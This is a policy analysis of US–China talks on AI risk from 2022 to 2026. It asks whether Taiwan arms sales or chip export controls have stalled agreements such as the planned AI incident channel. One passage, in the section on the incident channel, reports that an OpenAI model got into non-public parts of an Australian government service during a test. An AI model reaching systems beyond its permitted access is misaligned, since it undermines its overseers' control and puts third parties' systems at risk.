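Lin did not mention AI. Three weeks later, on August 7, a Chinese foreign affairs institute, CPIFA, held an unofficial AI dialogue by video with an American group led by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, took part. CPIFA's report, *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024), describes the discussion as candid and in-depth.

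On August 28, six weeks after the suspension, Sullivan finished two days of meetings with Wang near Beijing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) records that the two sides agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". Wang also told Sullivan that the United States should "stop arming Taiwan" and end its suppression of Chinese technology. Beijing was therefore still willing to put a second AI meeting in writing despite its anger over both disputes. Washington's account did not mention a second round, only that the two men had discussed "progress and next steps" on AI safety and other commitments from Woodside. Sullivan discussed AI risk with Xi the next day.

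Neither government is known to have officially blamed Taiwan or the chip controls for the lack of a second round. The AI talks seem to have lapsed. Diplomats use the phrase "an appropriate time" to avoid committing themselves, and Beijing may have privately decided against another round while arms sales continued. Lin had said in July that the United States had to respect China's "core interests" to create the conditions for dialogue, and China could have applied the same condition to AI without announcing it.

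A more mundane explanation is that time ran out. The Geneva meeting came six months after the presidents' agreement at Woodside. After August 28 Biden had less than five months left in office, and the election was in November. By then AI was no longer near the top of the list of American priorities. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), a senior official previewing the last Biden–Xi meeting described the year's military meetings and drug arrests in detail. On AI the official mentioned only "difficult but productive conversations", which the official said had led each country to co-sponsor the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. Asked what the president wanted to secure, the official named military and law enforcement contacts "in particular".

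### The nuclear statement

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On October 25, the United States had approved an air defence system and radars worth about $2 billion for Taiwan.

In July Beijing broke off consultations on nuclear weapons, citing four arms packages. The October sale was nearly twice as large as those four together, yet in November Beijing agreed to the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Large arms sales therefore do not always prevent agreement on AI.

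Part of the reason may be that the statement created no channel, restricted no programme and required no further meetings. It also came from a summit, which Xi had more reason to protect than a meeting of officials. But Sullivan writes that it took more than a year to negotiate. He says Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so Beijing had to be willing to differ from Moscow in public. The United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep humans in charge of nuclear use and China had not, according to the Star Tribune's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, so Beijing had further to move.

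If Sullivan has the timing right, the negotiations continued through the June arms sales, the July suspension and the October sale. The dispute over chips did not stop them either. Xi objected to American export controls in his opening remarks at Lima, Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Xi still agreed to the statement at the same meeting.

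Sixteen days later, on December 2, the Commerce Department issued new chip controls that limited sales of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. China retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. It did not withdraw the nuclear statement, and there was no second round of AI talks scheduled for it to cancel.

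In 2024 Beijing tended to retaliate in the same field as the US action it objected to. It answered chip controls with mineral controls, and arms sales to Taiwan with a halt to arms control talks. Talks on AI risk don't fit neatly under either trade or arms, which may have protected them, though two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

### A year without AI risk talks

Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team during the transition to continue the AI talks, but that its view was "far more laissez-faire" and it did not seem particularly interested. Sullivan is defending his own record, but the administration's public conduct supports his account. In February Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

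Trade took up most of the diplomacy in 2025. By April the United States had raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China had raised its own to 125 per cent. Negotiators agreed a truce in May, again in Geneva, and held several more rounds of talks on tariffs, rare earths, chips and the video app TikTok.

Export controls became bargaining tools. In April 2025 the United States required a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it agreed to grant licences. On September 29 it extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded on October 9 with broad limits on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers depend on.

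Trump and Xi settled this exchange in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, when each side suspended its newest restrictions for a year. Trump said afterwards that Taiwan had not come up. According to China's official account, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's summary of the deal covered fentanyl, soybeans, rare earths and export controls. AI was therefore on an official agenda in 2025 as a trade problem and, for Beijing, a possible area of cooperation, but AI risk does not seem to have been on one.

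In Busan, Washington relaxed its controls in exchange for rare earths and did not ask for progress on AI risk. The meeting shows that Beijing will make concessions when Washington relaxes its controls, but not whether it would make them on AI risk. It is therefore not a useful test of the technology-controls explanation.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. On December 17 the administration announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan. Beijing imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held large military exercises around the island. The two decisions should have had opposite effects on AI risk talks, but no talks were under way, and the decisions came too close together for anyone to have separated their effects.

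### What a few cases can show

In the table, a "shock" is a US decision on Taiwan arms or technology controls large enough that it might have affected AI risk talks.

| Date | Shock | Dispute | State of AI risk talks at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First broad chip controls | Technology | None existed | None began |
| October 17, 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Technology | None existed | China attended the UK summit on November 1; the presidents agreed on AI risk talks on November 15 |
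| December 2023 to April 2024 | $375 million in arms approvals and a $2 billion aid law | Taiwan | Officials were preparing Geneva | Geneva took place on May 14 |
| June 5 and 18, 2024 | $660 million in arms approvals | Taiwan | Geneva was just over | Beijing suspended arms control consultations on July 17, then agreed on August 28 to a second AI round that never took place |
| October 25, 2024 | About $2 billion in arms approvals | Taiwan | Second round promised, without a date | Nuclear statement on November 16 |
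| December 2, 2024 | Memory chip limits and 140 Entity List additions | Technology | Second round promised, without a date | No further talks before Biden left office |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for H20 chips | Technology | None under way | No change |
| September 29, 2025 | Entity List extended to subsidiaries | Technology | None under way | Washington suspended the rule after Busan; no AI risk talks |
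| December 8, 2025 | H200 sales approved (a relaxation) | Technology | None under way | No talks by the end of the year |
| December 17, 2025 | $11 billion arms package | Taiwan | None under way | No talks by the end of the year |

Only four of the shocks, those between the Woodside summit and Biden's departure, came while the two governments had AI risk talks to disrupt. Three concerned Taiwan. The talks went ahead after one, and the nuclear statement followed another. The June 2024 arms sales are the only plausible case of Taiwan stopping the AI talks, and even then, by Beijing's own account, China agreed to meet again. The fourth shock, over technology, came seven weeks before Biden left office, when a second round of talks was unlikely anyway.

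Beijing discussed AI risk both after Washington sold arms to Taiwan and after it tightened its chip rules, so neither step always makes Beijing refuse to talk. Either could still be a serious obstacle. If each large arms sale had a 40 per cent chance of stopping AI talks, for example, the talks would still continue through three sales in a row about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is about 0.22). The table also would not show a private warning that made Washington shrink or delay a sale.

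The longest gap in the table, from January 2025 onwards, began with a change of government in Washington. The disputes over Taiwan and technology controls were both active throughout, but there is no sign that China refused a request from the Trump administration for AI risk talks in 2025.

There is even less evidence about what the two sides could agree on once they met. It consists of one day of talks in Geneva and one sentence from Lima, and the fullest accounts of what went wrong in Geneva come mainly from the American side.

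## The talks in 2026

The AI risk talks, which had lapsed after the Geneva meeting, resumed in September 2026. Trump and Xi met that year in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. During the year the United States tightened its chip controls but held back its largest arms package for Taiwan, so the year's events are a better test of whether technology controls obstruct agreement than of whether Taiwan does.

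### From Beijing to New York

Trump's trip in mid-May was the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier, but Geopolitechs noted that Washington had still not formally announced any AI talks.

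Trump and Bessent confirmed the plan only in television interviews, Trump with less enthusiasm. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would work out how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Something similar had happened in August 2024, when Beijing recorded a promise of a second round of talks and Washington did not mention it. Both times, Beijing was more willing than Washington to put an AI meeting in writing. This counts against the idea that China is the side refusing to meet, although announcing talks carries little risk for Beijing and makes it look responsible.

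Bessent said in May that meetings could start within four to eight weeks, but the first took place at least 16 weeks later. In late July the two governments had not settled the participants, agenda or location, according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. One source said Chinese officials would need another month of internal discussion before deciding which ministries to send. On September 7, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, as Shao and Feng (2026) reported for Xinhua.

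Neither of the two main disputes readily explains the wait. According to Wu's *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (2026), the United States had paused that arms package after the Beijing summit. Washington had also held off blacklisting the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, to avoid raising tensions. In July, Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, did raise recent US trade curbs in a video call with Bessent. But the simplest explanation is that such talks take months to arrange. In 2026, about four months passed between the presidents' agreement and the first meeting, compared with six months before the Geneva meeting.

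The AI session finally took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. Officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent then spoke publicly about a proposal for the two governments to alert each other to dangerous incidents, as TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported. China's Commerce Ministry said less about AI, with its spokesperson covering the results on tariffs, trade and investment and adding only one sentence to note that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

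Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators took over in 2026. This gave AI a place in a series of meetings that both presidents cared about, and a senior official on each side who could get decisions made. It also tied AI risk to the trade truce, which runs only until January 10, 2027. One of the Reuters sources had said that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones, but a round of tariff negotiations four days before a summit was an unlikely setting for technical discussions.

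### The September agreements

The presidents' officials had done most of the work on AI before the two leaders met on September 24. US officials announced the plan for an incident line before the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Each government published a short paragraph on AI. The two paragraphs, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", followed by a communication channel for incidents, so the negotiators had evidently worked from a common text. After Geneva, by contrast, the two governments' published accounts differed on what the meeting was about.

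The American and Chinese versions differ in small but informative ways. In the American version, the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they agreed "on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, and the next exchange would take place "in November 2026". A session in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

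The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yet the Chinese summit list used "AI", and both the foreign ministry and Xi, in Shenzhen, kept using the term afterwards. Either the presidents never quite agreed on the name or the Chinese government did not feel bound by what they had said. The name is trivial, but the same doubt applies to more important agreements that only American officials have described.

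On September 28 a journalist asked Guo whether US–China talks would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called the AI Dialogue with Washington an integral part of a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

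American officials use a similar formula without the word "respect". The White House referred in May to "fairness and reciprocity", and Bessent referred in November to "balance and reciprocity". When Beijing suspended arms control consultations in 2024, its spokesperson demanded respect for China's core interests, referring to Taiwan. Beijing treats the AI Dialogue as one part of a relationship built on respect, which gives it a reason to suspend the dialogue after an arms sale to Taiwan, though it has not said that it would.

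### What the incident channel leaves open

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to. Bessent said each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements on what kind of incident would count, and staffing and follow-up were also open questions.

That threshold will be hard to settle. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records linked to individual patients. It is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about a case like this. The system belonged to a third country and the known harm was small, but another government would want to hear about a model that gets into a government's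 computers during a test.

A low threshold for sending warnings would produce many about minor events, while a high one may delay the first alert until after the damage has crossed a border. Each warning would also reveal something about an unreleased model's capabilities to a rival, so governments would be tempted to send fewer than they had promised. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, either side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

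Bessent's description also leaves out some cases. A government would report incidents involving "its" models, but anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) and run it anywhere. If criminals in another country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not know until Washington called. The channel would have to carry requests for help as well as warnings to cover such cases.

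Staffing matters because different officials would learn of different incidents. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but it is not the obvious place to call about a runaway program. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. If an AI agent broke into a military network, either line could apply, and neither government has explained which one it would use.

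Company employees would usually be the first to notice an incident. In July the Trump administration was still discussing with American developers voluntary standards for releasing new models. The government may have nothing to pass on unless companies have to report serious incidents promptly, so a channel that worked well would need a domestic reporting requirement. Such a requirement would change what companies do, which would bring the third rung of the ladder close to a substantive agreement, but nothing the two governments have published calls for one.

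Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but he warned that distrust could slow even those.

### Shenzhen and the missing session

On November 10 Bessent gave the fullest American account of the AI Dialogue's purpose. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected it to cover testing methods and ways of keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary included neither subject.

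Trump and Xi met nine days later for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They also had trade, farm purchases, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, which he described as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

Bessent described the understanding in two ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne quoted him, and then that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, because that is a military decision, but under the second the drone could be free to fire, because it might not be launching a major operation. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved".

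The Chinese account does not mention a military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words in his Shanghai speech in July. In the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

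Xi may have agreed to something at the meeting that his officials chose not to publish, or Treasury Secretary Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as a military commitment. Either way, the understanding is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which committed both presidents to the same principle. The evidence for a commitment in Shenzhen is Bessent's summary on television. The understanding would cover more, however, since the 2024 statement applied to only one kind of weapon.

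The two governments had also promised another AI exchange in November. They had still not announced a date on November 17, and no public record of a separate session had appeared by early December. The silence afterwards is better evidence that no session took place than the lack of an announcement beforehand, since the September session took place less than two weeks after the foreign ministry had refused to confirm it. Both sides publicised the New York session within days. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced on November 19 that officials had held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on November 13. An AI session would probably have received similar publicity.

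The governments could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. If it was, the standing dialogue has not yet held a working session of its own.

The table below compares the two versions of each outcome and places it on the ladder.

| Date | Outcome | American version | Chinese version | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
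| Mid-May | Agreement to hold AI talks | Television interviews; no formal announcement at first | Foreign ministry announcement on May 19 | 1, promised |
| September 20 | AI session in New York | Discussion of warnings about AI incidents | First AI dialogue under the trade consultations | 1 |
| September 25–26 | AI Dialogue | "Established"; next exchange "by" November | Agreed to establish; next exchange "in" November | 1, as a standing arrangement |
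| September 25–26 | Incident channel | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish | 3, promised |
| November 10 | Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Not in the public summary | 4, as an American hope |
| November 19 | Human role in military AI | Understanding between the presidents | General call for human control; no military agreement mentioned | 2, on the American account only |

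### A chip rule three days before a summit

On Monday, November 16, the US Commerce Department announced the limits on chips and rented computing power that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing had time to cancel or shorten the meeting or keep AI out of it. Instead, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and himself raised the security risks of AI.

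At least for summits, this rules out the strong version of the technology-controls explanation, in which a major new chip rule automatically stops Beijing from meeting or discussing AI risk. The meetings that followed the October 2023 chip limits were earlier evidence against it.

The 2026 talks also count against the idea that distrust triggers breakdowns. If distrust were the main obstacle, a spying scandal should stop talks, and one broke days before the summit. The New York Times reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman who had had an affair with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Bessent said the matter did not come up between the presidents.

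The Shenzhen meeting was a poor test of how Beijing treats ordinary talks, because Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific and would have embarrassed himself by cancelling. Three days is also very little time for a government to decide on retaliation. A working meeting of AI officials would have been much easier to drop, and the separate session due in November does not seem to have taken place. Beijing may have let it slip because of the chip rule, but neither government has said so, and the session had no public date even before the rule came out.

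The rule has also not yet had its full effect. The largest data centres have 90 days to get a licence. If that period starts on November 19, Chinese companies that rent from them may not lose access until mid-February 2027, after the Miami summit and the end of the trade truce. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could test the détente.

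Washington had also avoided more provocative steps, such as the blacklistings it was still holding back in July. The year's events therefore show how Beijing responds to a chip rule that Washington thought the relationship could survive, but not how it would respond to the harshest rule available.

The meeting also cannot show what substantive progress, if any, the controls prevented. Xi might have publicly confirmed the military understanding if the Commerce Department had waited a month, or he might have given the same general answer. Neither side's account of Shenzhen mentioned the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected, but Beijing had never publicly agreed to it.

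### The arms package that stayed on hold

The Taiwan explanation faced an easier test in 2026, because Trump did not approve the $14 billion arms package, which should have stopped the talks under this explanation. After the Beijing summit he said that he was undecided about the package, according to Blanchard and Lee (2026), in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*. On June 5 he told reporters, "We're looking at that", according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). In August the Republican congressman Michael McCaul said that he expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). On October 22 Taiwan was still waiting for Trump's approval, according to eNCA's *What's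 holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), and he had not given it by early December.

During the same months, the two governments agreed to talk, held an AI session, and promised a standing dialogue and an incident channel. The Taiwan explanation predicts such contact in a period without a big new arms sale.

However, the summits may explain both the hold and the talks. In September, Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) cited analysts who said Washington might delay the package because the presidents were due to meet twice more that year. Ma Chun-wei, a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Wu that neither side wanted to break things off and that the Taiwan issue would be "put aside temporarily". If Trump wanted the summits to succeed, he had reason both to withhold the arms and to agree to AI talks, so the talks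 might have gone ahead even if he had approved the package.

If Beijing did threaten to call off the Washington summit over the package, Taiwan may have shaped the talks all year without interrupting any meeting. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. His use of "keep" suggests that he was satisfied with the hold. But he did not say that the AI talks would suffer if the hold ended, at least in the Chinese account.

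Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, pointed out that neither government's list of September outcomes mentioned the island, according to IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026). Trump said that Xi had raised Taiwan but that they had not spent much time on it. Beijing may have kept Taiwan separate from AI, or it may already have had what it wanted for the time being.

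Progress in AI talks during a hold would be only weak evidence for the Taiwan explanation, while whether the talks survived an approved sale would be much stronger evidence. As an illustration, suppose the talks had an 80 per cent chance of advancing during a hold if the explanation is right and a 70 per cent chance if it is wrong. Someone who began the year undecided would be only about 53 per cent confident in the explanation if the talks advanced. Now suppose that Trump approves the package, and that the talks would have a 20 per cent chance of surviving a large sale if the explanation is right and a 70 per cent chance if it is wrong. That person's confidence would fall to about 25 per cent if the talks continued and rise to about 75 per cent if Beijing suspended them.

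Two facts limit how strong the Taiwan explanation can be. Before the hold, Xi hosted Trump and agreed to AI talks only five months after the $11 billion package of December 2025, so even a record sale did not prevent talks for long. The hold also applied only to new sales. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said in late September that existing sales were unchanged and that 66 F-16V fighter jets were ready for delivery. Beijing therefore accepted talks while Taiwan was still due to receive American weapons approved earlier.

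The hold on arms sales also produced no commitment beyond the third rung. If Taiwan were the main thing limiting what the two governments can agree on, more than six months without a new sale should have brought something more binding than a promised phone line. Beijing could reply that the sales have only been delayed. Ma called further arms sales "inevitable", and a government that expects a sale has less reason to build arrangements it may soon want to suspend. That would explain some caution over a lasting treaty, but it is a weaker explanation for why the two governments have not held a working session or decided who answers the phone.

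The Miami summit is the last of the four planned for 2026, so the analysts' reason for delay will weaken once it ends. If Trump then approves the package, what Beijing suspends will matter as much as whether it suspends anything. If it leaves the AI Dialogue but continues the trade consultations, that will be strong evidence for the Taiwan explanation. If it sanctions American defence companies, as it did in December 2025, and shelves the military memorandum while AI officials keep meeting, the trade setting may have protected the AI talks from the Taiwan dispute. Suspending everything would show that Taiwan can stop AI talks, but only as part of a general break.

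In early December 2026 the next session of the AI Dialogue had no public date. The second round promised in 2024 had none either, and that promise lapsed. Unless the governments set a date before Trump decides on the package, Beijing would have no meeting to cancel, and a suspension over Taiwan would be hard to tell from another lapsed promise.

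## How other US–China channels fared under Taiwan and technology disputes

US–China talks on AI risk have broken off too rarely to show much about what stops them. The two governments' military, drug and climate talks are older, and Beijing has publicly suspended several of them, usually giving a reason, and later resumed them.

### The eight channels Beijing closed in August 2022

Pelosi landed in Taipei on August 2, 2022. Three days later Beijing cancelled three military channels and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation. China's official list of these measures, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), gives her visit as the only reason.

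| Channel | First known return | Time closed | Known US concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Phone call, September 2024 | 25 months | None |
| Defence policy talks | Meeting, January 2024 | 17 months | None |
| Talks on military safety at sea | Meeting, April 2024 | 20 months | None |
| Return of illegal migrants | Charter flight to China, mid-2024 | About 23 months | None |
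| Legal assistance in criminal cases | No clear public date | Unclear | None known |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | No clear public date | Unclear | None known |
| Counternarcotics | Presidents' agreement, November 2023 | 15 months | Removal of a police institute from the Entity List |
| Climate talks | Presidents' agreement, November 2022 | 3 months | None |

Time and a summit seem to have been enough to restore these channels, and Washington is not known to have promised anything on Taiwan in return. Beijing agreed to restore military contacts at the Woodside summit in November 2023, even though Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as speaker, had received Taiwan's president in California that April.

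Climate talks resumed first because both governments wanted them. The change of president in Washington hurt them more. Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office, and regular climate talks with China lapsed, as the AI talks did.

### Counternarcotics and the police institute

Counternarcotics is the only one of the eight channels where the concession made for cooperation is known, and it involved a technology control. In May 2019, partly at Washington's request, China put all fentanyl-related drugs under legal control. A White House official later testified that direct shipments to the United States "went down to almost zero", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2022). But Mexican gangs began making fentanyl from Chinese chemicals, many of them legal, so Washington still needed Beijing's help.

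In May 2020 the Commerce Department added the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's police ministry, to the Entity List over alleged abuses of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The Congressional Research Service found that China then appeared to back away from further cooperation on drugs. The Chinese government argued that the listing also hurt its national narcotics laboratory, which identifies new forms of fentanyl. The Chinese embassy said in September 2021 that the listing had "greatly affected China's goodwill to help the U.S. in fighting drugs".

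The two sides met before Pelosi's trip but reached no agreement. In November 2021 American officials asked for closer monitoring of the chemicals and their buyers, according to Semafor. In Beijing the following March, Chinese officials asked Washington to lift the sanctions on the institute and the laboratory, criticise China less over drugs, and permanently control all fentanyl-related substances. When Beijing suspended cooperation in August, the White House's drug policy director, Rahul Gupta, called the Taiwan visit a "pretext".

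Gupta had an interest in saying so, but the dates support his claim. Cooperation had been failing for two years, and Beijing had asked for the delisting four months before the visit. A count of official suspensions would still attribute this one to Taiwan.

On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) took effect the next day. Its docket number begins with 231114, which appears to be a date. If so, the Bureau was already processing the removal the day before the presidents met. The rule deletes only the institute's entry, but *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'* (Yang, 2023) reported that China's narcotics commission had announced the laboratory's removal too.

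American officials openly described the removal as a trade. The State Department's spokesperson called the listing "a barrier" to cooperation (Ching 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Matthew Axelrod, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the listing had been an "impediment" (South China Morning Post, *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*).

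Beijing quickly took some steps on counternarcotics. It warned its chemical companies that it would enforce the law, and it closed some of them. The White House's *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing* (2024) describes this as China's first enforcement since 2017 against sellers of chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Beijing also sent 145 incident reports to an international drug database, its first in nearly three years. A joint working group met in Beijing on January 30, 2024.

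So a technology control can obstruct cooperation on another issue, and Washington can remove the obstacle by making a concession. Beijing also settled for less than it had asked for, since the United States did not permanently control fentanyl-related substances until 2025.

Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution would give the blacklist less importance. In *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, she argues that China cooperates on drugs with countries it has good relations with, withholds cooperation when relations sour, and followed this "standard script" in 2022. On that view, the summit restored cooperation and the delisting was a courtesy. The two came a day apart, so their timing cannot show whether she is right. Beijing's request in March 2022 suggests that the listing mattered in its own right, but Beijing might not have accepted the same offer in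 the middle of the Taiwan crisis.

Some members of Congress disliked the precedent. Representative Cory Mills asked whether the United States would take Huawei off the list in return for help on climate change. Washington later made a different concession. In 2025 Trump put a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then halved it after the Busan meeting in return for Chinese action on the chemicals used to make the drug. Washington gave up less in this second deal than it appeared to, because it was reducing a tariff it had imposed that same year. By September 2026 the two police forces had arrested dozens of suspects in joint cases, according to Xinhua.

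### Military contacts

Disputes over Taiwan disrupt military talks more than any other US–China talks, but in 2023 sanctions were also an obstacle. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to meet his Chinese counterpart, Li Shangfu, in Singapore that June, and China declined. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 for overseeing an arms purchase from Russia, and China had demanded that it lift the sanctions first, according to Bloomberg's *US Says China Declined Request to Meet Austin in Singapore*. Chinese officers confirmed that the sanctions were a reason for the refusal, the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*.

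The United States kept its sanctions on Li Shangfu, China's defense minister. Beijing dismissed him in October 2023 for reasons unrelated to the sanctions and later appointed Dong Jun, whom the United States had not sanctioned. This removed the obstacle to a meeting without either side giving way, and US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met Dong in Singapore in May 2024.

Arms sales to Taiwan interrupted the contacts again that November. Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and American officials said he had cited the sales (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Days earlier, Xi had agreed to the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons.

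A senior American defence official doubted the stated reason, pointing out that Beijing had previously blamed sanctions, the US shootdown of a Chinese spy balloon, and Pelosi. American officials also admitted that the talks achieve little. Beijing therefore loses little by cancelling them, which may be why it does so often.

Beijing broke off discussions about a visit to China by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, after the record arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. In May 2026 it signalled that it could not approve a trip until Trump decided on the next package. The visit was still blocked in August, but Sing Tao Daily's *Defence under secretary's China visit reportedly blocked* (2026) also mentions disagreements over his meetings and doubts within the Pentagon about the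 trip.

Lower-ranking officers kept meeting. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two militaries held their annual talks on safety at sea in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Beijing had cancelled these talks in 2022, but this time it went ahead with them in the week of the new chip rule, while Colby was still waiting for an invitation.

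Divisions within the US administration were holding up the crisis communication memorandum that the two militaries promised in September, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026). If that is right, neither Taiwan nor chips explains the delay. The AI incident channel also needs several American agencies to agree on who does what, so it could easily stall in the same way.

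### How Beijing answers chip controls

Beijing is not known to have formally closed a channel in response to any US chip control since October 2022. It challenged the first round of controls at the World Trade Organization. In October 2023 it announced licensing for graphite exports three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and its later mineral limits also followed new American restrictions within days. After Beijing announced rare earth limits in October 2025, Trump, not Xi, threatened to skip their meeting.

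Beijing responds to arms sales to Taiwan by sanctioning American defence companies, holding military exercises around the island and closing talks. The three known closures since 2023 in which it cited arms sales all concerned defence or arms control: the nuclear consultations of July 2024, Dong's refusal that November and Colby's visit. Beijing suspended drug and climate cooperation in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, because it treats a visit by a senior politician as a more direct challenge to its claim on the island than a weapons contract. The Taiwan explanation for the lack of agreement on AI risk mostly emphasises arms sales, but on this record it should give more weight to political visits.

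Bargaining leverage would explain the difference. China's limits on mineral exports hurt American manufacturers, so Washington has a reason to offer something to get them lifted, as it did in Busan. Beijing has no comparable leverage over US arms sales to Taiwan.

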